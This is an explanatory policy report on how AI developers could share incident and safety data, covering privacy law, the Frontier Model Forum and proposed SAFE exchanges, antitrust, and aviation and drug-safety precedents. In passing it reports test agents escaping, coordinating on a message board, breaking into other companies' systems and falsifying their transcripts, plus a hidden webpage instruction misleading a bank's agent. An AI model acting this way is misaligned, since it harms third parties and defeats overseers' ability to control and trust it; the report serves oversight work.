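Removing names wouldn't necessarily take the records outside the GDPR. The law doesn't cover anonymous data, and in September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data may be personal for the sender but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. But a body that collects records from several developers to match people would find it hard to argue that it can't identify them.

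A business customer usually decides why and how its data is used, and the developer acts on the customer's instructions. So even a developer with a good legal argument couldn't send the bank's records to a shared body on its own initiative.

### What US law restricts

The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind. The most relevant statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which forbids companies that provide communication or storage services to the public from disclosing the contents of their customers' messages. Exceptions include disclosure with consent and disclosure to protect the provider's own rights or property. It is unclear how far the Act covers chatbots, because users write to the company itself rather than through it to someone else.

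Where the Act does apply, it restricts the sharing of account information less than the sharing of message text. A provider may generally give account information to another private company, but needs legal process or an exception to give it to a government. A US developer could therefore tell a rival that it had flagged an account more easily than it could share the conversation, and could give account information to a private record holder more easily than to a government agency.

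But the records might lose some protection once they reach a private holder, because the Act restricts companies that serve the public, and a monitoring body might not count as one. Developers also have to keep their privacy promises, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat breaking one as a deceptive practice.

### What a pooled store would expose

The holder of a pooled store would face the same demands as OpenAI and have more to hand over. Parties to a US lawsuit can subpoena organisations outside it, so a plaintiff suing one developer could seek evidence from the holder. The holder might have records from three developers, already matched by person. A judge could narrow the request, but Wang's orders suggest it would be unwise to count on this.

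A promise to delete records after 30 days offers limited protection because a court can suspend the deletion, and only records the holder never received are safe from such an order. Willison noted when the order came that OpenAI had a 30-day deletion policy for temporary chats and for outputs from its paid API.

Records can also be put to uses they weren't collected for. After Wang ordered OpenAI to give the 20 million conversations to the publishers suing it, she ordered it to give them to the plaintiffs in a related class action too, according to a memorandum by OpenAI (2025). The publishers also learned that OpenAI had a set of 78 million conversations with identifying details already removed, and demanded those. Any cleaned and searchable collection is likely to attract similar requests, and a monitoring body would have to build one to do its job.

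A store of several developers' conversations would also attract thieves, since it would be a more valuable target than any one developer's store. In July, the agents got into OpenAI's own systems.

### The case against deleting

Records kept for only 30 days are often deleted before investigators need them. If OpenAI had kept its test records for only 30 days, the agents' first messages, from May, would have been gone before it connected them with the attack on Hugging Face. Keeping those records invaded no customer's privacy because they came from OpenAI's own tests, but an attack by a customer's agents could take just as long to discover.

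People with something to hide also have more reason to delete their chats. That includes Wang's user with the paywall trick and the fraudster, who could use temporary chats for everything. Most people who delete a conversation probably just want privacy, and nobody has published good evidence of how much deleted chats differ from those that are kept. Wang had OpenAI run a sampling exercise that might have helped answer this, but the result is blacked out in the publishers' motion.

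These are strong arguments for keeping some records longer, but much weaker ones for moving them into a shared store. A developer could keep tests of its own agents for a year or more, delete most customers' chats on the normal schedule, and preserve particular accounts when there is a reason to. The settlement over the 90 domains works roughly like this. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for one user, region or product, partly so they can offer a court a narrower alternative to keeping everything.

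The same controls would be useful for monitoring. If one developer warned another about the fraudster, the second could preserve his account before the 30 days ran out, without sending anyone his conversations. The warning would have to arrive in time, so the developers would need a channel for sending it.

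## Two industry exchanges: the Frontier Model Forum and SAFE

Six of the largest AI companies, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, already have a channel of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the six companies signed a voluntary agreement to warn one another about attacks on their models and dangerous things the models can do. In August 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, a larger group of technology companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect reports of security incidents involving AI agents.

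### What the Forum's members tell one another

The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and members can share threat indicators or the attacker's likely identity. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

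The importer's hidden instruction would fit the first category, which includes adversarial inputs. OpenAI could probably have told its rivals in June, under the heading of model autonomy, that its agents had built a message board. The bank fraud spread over three developers probably falls outside the exchange. The fraudster doesn't break into a model or get around its safeguards, and the Forum designed the exchange for risks to national security and public safety.

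The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which members may use the information they receive, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and fixing weaknesses in their own systems. A member may also use the information in training, but only to make a model safer. For instance, it could use a rival's collection of jailbreaks to train a model to refuse such requests, but it couldn't use a rival's report on a new capability to plan a competing product.

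That last rule is meant to protect trade secrets but would be hard to enforce. Engineers who learn that a rival's unreleased model can find software flaws by itself will still know that when they plan their own work. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property, but its public documents don't explain how anyone checks what recipients do with the information.

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum's progress report on the first year, describes the results positively. Members shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum used some of it to write guidance and build test sets for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum adds that the exchange led to "concrete safety and security improvements"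 at member companies.

Neither document gives the number of warnings the members sent, which companies sent them or how quickly the others acted, and neither describes an attack that one company stopped because of another's warning. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published collection of jailbreaks would help attackers, but the Forum could safely publish the number of warnings and the share that led to a repair. The only sharing it describes in detail took place before the agreement and concerned jailbreaks and threat reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had published anyway. The claims may well be true, but for now they come only from the companies taking part.

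The exchange relies on someone at one company noticing a problem, deciding that it is worth sharing and telling counterparts at the others. Nothing in the public descriptions suggests that members continuously send each other logs or counts, or that one member can search another's records. So the exchange can't be used to measure how often agents misbehave, since a month without reports of escaped agents might only mean that nobody had looked.

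### Clues about copied models

The best-documented use of the exchange is to protect members' businesses from adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, which is often much cheaper than training from scratch. Developers do this with their own models and sometimes allow customers to do it. They call it adversarial when a competitor collects the answers in breach of their terms.

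According to an April 2026 Bloomberg story, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information through the Forum to detect such harvesting, find out who is responsible and stop it. The story, carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, relies on unnamed people, but OpenAI confirmed that it takes part. Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of harvesting Claude's answers.

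The three developers haven't published what they send each other, but a warning might work like this. Suppose a harvester opens 3,000 accounts, split evenly among them. Anthropic notices that 1,000 of its accounts send questions built from the same template, at all hours, and pay with a handful of cards. It passes on the template, the network addresses and a scrambled version of the card numbers. OpenAI searches its own logs for these, finds its 1,000 accounts and decides what to do about them. Neither company has to show the other a customer's conversations.

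Finding the fraudster requires the same comparison on a much smaller scale. A harvester is easier to find because he has to send a huge number of requests, while a fraudster may send three. Developers also have a stronger reason to look for the harvester, because they are his victims, while the fraudster's victim is a bank. According to one of the unnamed people in the Hindustan Times story, US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit.

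There is also a safety argument for this sharing, because a copied model often lacks the original's safeguards. But the three companies had not shown how much Chinese models rely on distillation, and it is hard to separate protecting the public from protecting profits when the threat is a cheaper competitor. Because of that overlap, the companies weren't sure what antitrust law allowed them to tell each other, so even this sharing remained limited in April.

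### SAFE's events and deadlines

SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group founded on 27 July 2026 to develop open security tools for software and agents. The Linux Foundation, the host organisation, explains in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) that staff from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Red Hat and others wrote the draft, which the alliance published on 4 August. SAFE is modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. By 4 August, the alliance had more than 120 members. The Greek trade site InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026) lists Uber, Visa and Capital One among them, along with two members of the Forum, Amazon and Microsoft.

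According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report any AI system that accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the probing is unauthorised. They would also have to report certain near misses. In the words of the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would still have to report an agent that attacked a real system because it thought it was in a simulation.

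This list covers break-ins better than bad decisions. When the importer's hidden text fooled the bank's agent, the agent only read a website it had permission to read and then gave the wrong rating. That doesn't clearly match any of the three events, though other banks would want to know about it.

| When | What a SAFE member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
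| Within 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Within four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| Within 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| Within 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

Cybersecurity Dive, which reported the 72-hour deadline, adds that the 30-day report would be subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints". A company could fairly easily use that phrase to justify a delay.

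If OpenAI had been a member of SAFE in July and its deadlines had run from 20 July, when it connected its agents with the attack, its first report would have been due on 24 July, its public one by 19 August and its update on repairs by 18 October. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July and published its technical report on 26 August, so these deadlines wouldn't have changed much. An earlier report would have mattered more. If staff had reported the message board they found on 27 June as a near miss, SAFE would have known about it by 2 July, nine days before the break-in. But staff had advised that the test could continue, and people may not report an event they don't think is serious, whatever the rules require.

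Reports of near misses are still the most promising part of the SAFE proposal. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues that agents don't fit the existing system for reporting software flaws, because there is no flaw to patch when an agent misuses access it shouldn't have had. He expects the most valuable reports to be of agents that test a boundary and fail, since those attempts, unlike breaches, never make the news.

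### Evidence, and who would want to hand it over

After an incident, members would preserve prompts, traces, tool calls and records of the identities, permissions and credentials the agent used. That is close to what Ezell and colleagues wanted investigators to have. Preservation would help prevent the loss of records that are normally deleted after 30 days, but only once somebody recognised the incident, and it can't recover records under zero retention. The preserved file would also be dangerous if it contained working passwords, so a company should cancel those first.

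Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that he thinks of the harness as the agent's flight recorder. The comparison works if the harness sends its records somewhere the agent can't reach. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts, so SAFE's reviewers would also want logs from the affected company. They might get them if that company is a member, as Hugging Face is.

SAFE would look through these reports for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them. It might publish tests, detection rules or settings that other companies could copy. For example, after several reports like OpenAI's, it might advise developers to let test agents download from a shared package store but never write to it. The Linux Foundation says SAFE would be governed independently, and no single company or part of the industry would control its findings. Government agencies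 could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

Having regulators as observers can still cause problems, because a regulator that hears a confidential report can't easily ignore it. SAFE has no formal safe harbour, meaning a legal promise not to punish companies for what they volunteer, and its organisers couldn't create one alone. Members could promise not to sue each other over a report, but only legislators or regulators could limit what the government does with it. A plaintiff could also still subpoena SAFE, much as the publishers demanded OpenAI's logs. Anyone who writes a first report within four business days will write it before they know the cause, and a lawyer will probably advise them to leave a good deal out.

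The alliance is counting on companies to join anyway, because security teams are used to sharing information about attackers. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback". But Nvidia helped write the draft, and the companies with the most to report hadn't joined. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance, though models from both had escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems. In early September the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a current request for comments.

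### Where the two exchanges miss each other

| | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In use since March 2025 | Draft, open for comment |
| Holder | Members exchange information through the Forum's system | SAFE receives reports; members preserve the evidence |
| Scope | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities of frontier models | Security incidents and near misses involving agents |
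| Trigger | A member decides that something is worth sharing | An event on a defined list |
| Membership | Six large developers | Developers, deployers, cloud and tool providers, researchers and others |
| Publication | General updates and some guidance | Preliminary incident reports, when appropriate, and recommended controls |

OpenAI belongs to the Forum and Hugging Face to the alliance behind SAFE, so neither exchange would have put the two companies in touch in July. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both groups, but they can't simply pass what they learn through the Forum to SAFE, because the agreement limits sharing to Forum members. The Forum plans to try sharing with outside parties, starting with other frontier developers, a group that would not include a company in Hugging Face's position.

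The groups also disagree, at least implicitly, about how much reporting to require. In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing, which is voluntary and continuous, from incident reporting, which a law usually requires once an event passes some threshold. It thinks near misses should generally be shared voluntarily, because a duty to report every odd event would make the important reports harder to find. It also warns that companies will tell each other less if doing so could oblige them to tell a regulator, and that short deadlines produce unreliable reports.

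These concerns are reasonable, though they come from the companies that such duties would bind. SAFE's staged deadlines partly address the last one, since a first report needn't explain the cause if a fuller one follows. A defined trigger also has an advantage over a purely voluntary exchange. If Hugging Face reports an attack and the company whose agents carried it out doesn't, SAFE can ask that company why. The Forum's agreement, as far as the public can tell, doesn't require members to share anything.

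### The antitrust problem

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain competition. Sharing information isn't illegal in itself, and courts usually judge it by its likely effects. The risk is highest when rivals exchange current prices, customer lists or plans, because each can then predict what the others will do and has less reason to compete.

Sharing a jailbreak carries little of this risk, because a company learns almost nothing from it about its rival's plans. Sharing counts of use by industry carries more, since they show where a competitor is strong. Capabilities of concern may be the most sensitive part of the Forum's agreement, because rivals who are warned that an unreleased model can break into networks also learn roughly how good that model is and perhaps how soon it will be released.

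A careful exchange would also let each company decide what to do with the evidence it receives. For example, one developer might tell another about the fraudster's card, and the second might check its own records before closing his account. If all three developers instead agreed in advance to refuse anyone one of them had flagged, the agreement could look like a group boycott, and a journalist mistakenly matched to the fraudster would have no other developer to turn to.

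Until US agencies withdrew it in 2023, lawyers could use guidance written for health care, which other industries also followed, as a rough guide to pooling statistics. The agencies said they would normally not challenge an exchange of price and cost data if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed, and no company accounted for more than a quarter of any figure. The earlier example of three developers adding up their secret counts would not have qualified because it had too few contributors, and three-month-old data is of little use against an attack in progress. Pooling counts of fraud attempts might well be lawful, because they are much less sensitive than prices, but a company's lawyers would now have to reach that conclusion without the guidance.

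A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 gives AI developers a reason to be more cautious, and may have made them so already. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development, which would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs rely mainly on an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September, and on approving replies that the leaders of the other three companies posted the same day. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several companies asked governments to support a global slowdown of automated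 AI development.

The suit shows how plaintiffs can use contacts between rivals as evidence of an agreement, though it isn't about sharing safety data and the plaintiffs don't object if a company slows down by itself. If plaintiffs can build a complaint on public posts, they would want to read a confidential exchange between companies about one another's unreleased models.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies needn't wait for an exemption to start, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Both may be right, depending on what the companies discuss. The Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks since 2025 without a waiver, but an agreement about how fast to develop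 models restricts competition much more directly.

### How cybersecurity companies share

Security teams faced the same problem long before AI agents, and Congress solved part of it. Since the late 1990s, US companies have formed information sharing and analysis centres, usually one for each industry. Banks use theirs to exchange attackers' addresses and methods. Members mark each warning with a colour to show how widely it may be shared. Recipients may not pass on a red warning, but they may share a green one within the wider community as long as they don't publish it.

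The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave this practice legal protection. Companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose and follow the Act's rules. The Act also protects them from lawsuits over the sharing, and the government generally can't use indicators it receives under the Act to take enforcement action against the sender's lawful activities. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The Act doesn't protect price fixing or exchanges of customer lists and competitive plans.

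The importer's page address and its hidden wording would probably qualify, because the wording is a method of defeating the bank's checks. A break-in by an agent should also qualify. The Act is less clearly useful for the other information a pooled view would need. Distillation takes answers through accounts that the developer opened, and the Act excludes conduct that only breaches a consumer service's terms. An agent that lies to its own user, or a model with a worrying new ability, may not be a cybersecurity threat. The Act also would not cover routine counts or traces from agents that had done nothing wrong.

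The protection is also temporary. The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it about six weeks later, but only for a limited time. A company deciding whether to build a long-term exchange would have to consider that the protection might lapse again.

An AI version could follow the Act's structure by defining what companies may share and for what purpose, and protecting only that. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, partly to deal with distillation. A centre would give companies a place to share information, but defining what they may share is harder. Too narrow a definition would leave out near misses, while too broad a definition could let companies use a safety exchange to discuss which customers to serve or when to release a model.

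### A Standards Authority as the holder

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have another organisation that could receive incident reports. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. The proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

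The fullest public account of the plan is 李's Chinese summary of that report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The authority would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, support outside testing of models before release, and accredit auditors. The companies hadn't decided who could join, whether the authority would test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models for the US government. All of this comes from unnamed people, and the summary doesn't mention the authority holding logs or traces.

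The three companies had first wanted the government involved. According to 李, the White House considered a joint public-private body but stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, objected publicly. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products and that no single body, public or private, should govern the industry. Meta already shares warnings through the Forum, so it seems to object to common rules rather than to exchanging information.

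The objection has some force because the three companies would help define which models count as "frontier" and what their developers must do. A small developer of open models might find the requirements too expensive, and 李 reports that some people in the industry fear this. But Zuckerberg's alternative would not solve the July problem, because a company can be entirely responsible for its own product and still not know that its agents are inside someone else's servers.

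The model for the authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). FINRA is a private body that writes rules for US stockbrokers, inspects them and fines them. It also offers a precedent for pooling records across companies. One of its subsidiaries runs the Consolidated Audit Trail, to which brokers must report every order in US-listed shares and options, from when a customer places it until it is carried out or cancelled. Each customer has the same code at every broker, so regulators can follow one trader across competing companies, whereas nobody can follow the fraudster across the three accounts.

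But brokers take part because the law requires it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA. That supervision has also helped to shield some of the securities industry's self-regulation from antitrust suits. Without government oversight, an AI authority could not make Meta join, and a rival developer that failed its standards could bring an antitrust suit. Even with legal backing, the audit trail took more than a decade to complete after the SEC ordered it in 2012. In 2025, the SEC let brokers stop sending most individual customers' names and addresses because of the risk of theft.

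Separately, ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and six governments, including Canada's and France's, have backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to give early warnings, allow some independent testing, and monitor and report on their systems. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments haven't signed, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

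## Pooled flight data and distributed drug-safety queries

Competing US airlines have put their flight records into a shared safety programme for almost twenty years. US health insurers let a regulator search their records for signs of harmful drugs, but keep the records themselves. Both arrangements have run long enough to show results, and they take opposite approaches to who holds the data.

### A near miss that stayed inside one airline

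On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, and everyone on board died. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

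The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon concluded that people would report more if reports went to someone other than the regulator. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the work, and its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. SAFE's organisers took this system as their model.

Anyone involved in aviation can send NASA an account of something that went wrong. Each form has a strip with the sender's name and contact details, which NASA's analysts can use to ask questions. They then time-stamp the strip and return it without keeping a copy. They also remove anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and sent 36 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard. It has received more than 2.3 million reports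 in all.

Pilots have a selfish reason to report as well. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who broke a rule and reported it can avoid a fine or a licence suspension, on these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
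- The pilot can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The returned strip is the proof, so the pilot keeps the only document that connects them to the report. The immunity covers only the penalty. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still put a finding on the pilot's record. NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. The FAA says NASA has never breached the confidentiality of other reports.

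These reports come from individuals, and AI companies could learn from that. SAFE would take reports from its member companies, so a manager, and probably a lawyer, would have to agree first. Under a system like NASA's, one of the OpenAI staff who saw the agents' message board on 27 June could have reported it alone, without deciding whether it was serious enough to stop the test. Engineers are bound by confidentiality agreements, so they would need protection against penalties from their employer as well as from the government.

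Voluntary reports are much less useful for measuring how often something happens, because a month with more reports may have been more dangerous or pilots may have been more conscientious about reporting. Airlines use flight recorders to measure rates.

### What the airlines contribute, and who holds it

The FAA and the airlines started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) in 2007. ASIAS gives the number of founding airlines as seven, but *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, gives it as 11. American, Delta, Southwest and United had all joined by 2009. In a report to Congress, the FAA (2020) listed 45 commercial carriers, including every major US airline. The programme now has more than 220 members, many of them operators of helicopters and private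 aircraft.

Airlines contribute two main kinds of private data. One is flight data that they routinely download from their aircraft, such as speed, height, thrust and flap position. The other is safety reports from airline staff, collected under a scheme that protects people who admit mistakes. By 2020, ASIAS had access to more than 31 million flight records and about 500,000 safety reports, including reports from air traffic controllers and others. ASIAS analysts combine the flight data and safety reports with radar tracks, weather records and public accident databases.

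MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, holds the pooled flight data. Each airline signs an agreement with MITRE and continues to own the data it submits, which no other airline can open. A board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions decides which studies the analysts may carry out. Airlines remove the names of crews and companies before submitting data, and the intake process removes details such as the aircraft's tail number.

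Participants agree not to use the data to punish anyone, with exceptions for individual staff. Under the FAA's *AC 120-66C Appendix B*, an employee's report loses its special protection from public disclosure if reviewers later find that it falls under the scheme's exclusions. For airlines, the promise is strong enough that the FAA keeps the confidential data from its own inspectors. In 2013, only about 70 FAA accounts had access to any of it, mostly for people who ran the programme or sat on its safety teams. Of the inspectors and analysts surveyed by auditors, 292 knew of ASIAS, and 216 of those said that seeing national trends would improve their work. In a follow-up audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still couldn't see these trends.

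This restriction helps secure the airlines' cooperation, but it has a serious drawback, because an inspector responsible for one airline may not know that its rivals have had repeated problems with the same aircraft. The FAA could presumably give inspectors the trends without naming any airline, as the auditors recommended in 2013, but it has been very reluctant to do anything that might worry the airlines.

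### ASIAS began with federated queries

In its first years, ASIAS worked more like the drug-safety system. *Common Cause* (Rosenkrans, 2009) describes how the airlines gave MITRE network access to data on their own servers, and how analysts ran queries across all 22 of them. Flight Safety Foundation described this as new, since until 2008 an airline had no good way to compare its safety record with the industry's.

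The arrangement made it hard to study individual flights. When the analysts investigated collision-avoidance alerts, the flight data gave exact locations but the pilots' reports didn't. They couldn't match a report to the data from the same flight because neither still contained the details that would link them. Michael Basehore, who managed the programme at the FAA, told Rosenkrans it "would have been wonderful" to have the two tied together, but the analysts had to compare them "generically".

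In 2015, members agreed to let ASIAS link their records for each flight. MITRE's system now combines the flight data, the radar track and any reports into a "flight story". It encrypts and removes the details that identify the flight before linking the records, and analysts work with the de-identified result. The airlines accepted this only after eight years of seeing how MITRE handled their data. That suggests AI developers probably wouldn't agree to a common store of traces at the outset, though they might accept one later.

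### Twenty-five short takeoffs at San Francisco

The best-documented hazard is mixing up runway numbers. In 2017 an airliner crew at San Francisco prepared for takeoff using figures for runway 10L, then took off from runway 01L, which was 4,220 feet shorter. They had chosen a low thrust setting, which airlines like on long runways because it reduces engine wear. The aircraft left the ground with 400 feet of usable runway remaining. The crew reported the incident, according to the FAA's *Risk of Runway Number Transposition Leading to a possible “Runway Overrun”*, an alert sent to airlines in September 2018.

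Their airline searched its own flight data and found earlier, less serious cases. Among other changes, it removed the figures for runway 10L from the software its crews used at San Francisco, and it told the ASIAS team. The analysts searched the national archive and found another 25 takeoffs by several airlines at San Francisco with less than 1,000 feet of runway remaining.

The analysts learned what to look for from the crew's report and used the flight data to find out how often it happened. Without the pool, the first airline would have fixed its own software, and the others might not have known they had a problem. But the pooled data couldn't show why the 25 takeoffs came so close to the end of the runway. The FAA thought some of the crews had probably mixed up the runway numbers too, and it left the airlines to investigate their own operations.

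An earlier study is stronger evidence for pooling, because no airline could have found the cause alone. Pilots had complained of frequent terrain warnings when approaching airports near mountains. Analysts studied the area around Oakland and traced many of the warnings to the FAA, which had incorrectly set some of the minimum altitudes its controllers used. Don Gunther, then head of safety at Continental Airlines, said that an airline looking only at its own warnings would have missed this. If agents from several developers kept failing on the same payment service, the fault might also lie with the service, but each developer would be inclined to blame its own model.

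Collecting good safety data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Michigan Public (2025) reports 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft there between October 2021 and December 2024, among 944,179 commercial flights. In 85 of them, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, from the NTSB, which investigates US air crashes, blames the FAA, among others, for not analysing such data properly or acting on it in time. The NTSB criticised the FAA rather than ASIAS, but a pool of AI records could easily go unused in the same way.

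### How an airline compares itself with the rest

An airline can log in to a portal and see its own rates beside the combined rate for other members, without seeing any rival's figures. Analysts and 22 airlines first had to agree on what to count. For example, an approach counts as unstable if the aircraft descends faster than 1,500 feet a minute for at least three seconds while below 500 feet.

Southwest Airlines found this comparison useful but difficult. Its staff knew the airline's approaches had become more stable over the years, but not whether the current figure was excellent or just better than before. They then spent longer than expected checking that the combined figure measured the same thing as theirs. Airlines fly different aircraft, whose warning systems work differently, and an airline new to the work might not know which of its alerts were false.

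The data also had large gaps. In 2013, only 24 of the 44 member airlines supplied flight data, which covered about 41% of US airline flights. One airline captured only 60 to 75% of its data each month because it didn't have enough maintenance staff to download the rest. AI developers will probably have at least as much trouble counting how often an agent exceeds its authority as airlines had measuring how fast an aircraft descends.

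### Asking insurers about a blood thinner

In 2007, Congress told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to build a system to search existing health records for harm from approved drugs. The FDA tested the idea in a pilot called Mini-Sentinel and launched the full Sentinel System in 2016. The organisations that hold the records include large insurers, such as Humana, and healthcare providers, such as Kaiser Permanente.

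Each partner keeps its records and translates a copy into a common data model, a set of tables with the same names and columns at every partner. One table lists the drugs that pharmacies dispensed, another lists diagnoses, and another shows when each person was insured. Patients appear under arbitrary numbers that only the partner can trace back to a person. To run a query, a coordinating centre in Boston sends every partner the same program. Each partner runs it on its own computers, checks the output and normally returns only totals.

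One of the first important questions was about dabigatran, a drug that prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The FDA approved it in October 2010 as an alternative to warfarin, which doctors had used for decades. Both drugs can cause dangerous bleeding. Over the following year, the FDA received many reports of serious and fatal bleeding in people on dabigatran, far more than for warfarin. But doctors are more likely to report a reaction to a new drug than to a familiar one, so the reports couldn't show which drug caused more bleeding.

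The query went roughly like this:

1. The FDA put the question in a form that insurance records could answer. Among people with atrial fibrillation who start either drug, how often does a hospital treat them for bleeding in the gut or the brain?
2. Programmers turned it into codes and dates. They looked for people who started either drug between 19 October 2010 and the end of 2011, had a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in the previous six months and had not recently used either drug.
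3. Each partner ran the program and returned its number of patients, the days they spent on the drug and the number of bleeds.
4. The centre added up the answers.

| | Dabigatran | Warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| New users | About 10,600 | About 43,500 |
| Bleeds in the gut | 16 | 160 |
| Rate per 100,000 days on the drug | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Bleeds in the brain | 8 | 109 |
| Rate per 100,000 days on the drug | 0.8 | 2.4 |

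Both kinds of bleeding were less than half as common with dabigatran as with warfarin. In November 2012 the FDA announced that bleeding did not appear to be more common with dabigatran.

A later study supported the first query's result for bleeding in the brain but contradicted its result for the gut. The FDA published the study in 2014, using data on more than 134,000 patients aged 65 or over in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. It adjusted for differences between the people taking each drug. Patients on dabigatran had about a third as many brain bleeds as those on the older drug, but 28% more serious gut bleeds. The FDA attributed the change to the larger, older group of patients and the better method. The first query hadn't adjusted for age or other illnesses, so if doctors gave the new drug to healthier people, it would have looked safer than it was.

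Unadjusted figures from a central pool of the same records would have led to the same wrong answer. But federated queries make this kind of mistake harder to notice, because analysts can't browse the records and see that one group is older. They have to think to check for an age difference, then send another program. Sentinel's later programs can match similar patients within each partner's data before comparing them.

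Insurance records have other weaknesses. They exist to get bills paid, so they often leave out smoking, weight and drugs bought without a prescription, such as aspirin, which also causes bleeding. Diagnosis codes may be wrong, so the FDA sometimes has to ask partners to retrieve the medical charts for a sample of cases. The most recent months are incomplete until the bills are settled. People also change insurers, which makes it easy to miss harms that take years to develop, such as cancer. Someone who moves from one partner to another may be counted twice.

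### Central pool or federated queries?

| | Central pool, as in ASIAS today | Federated queries, as in Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
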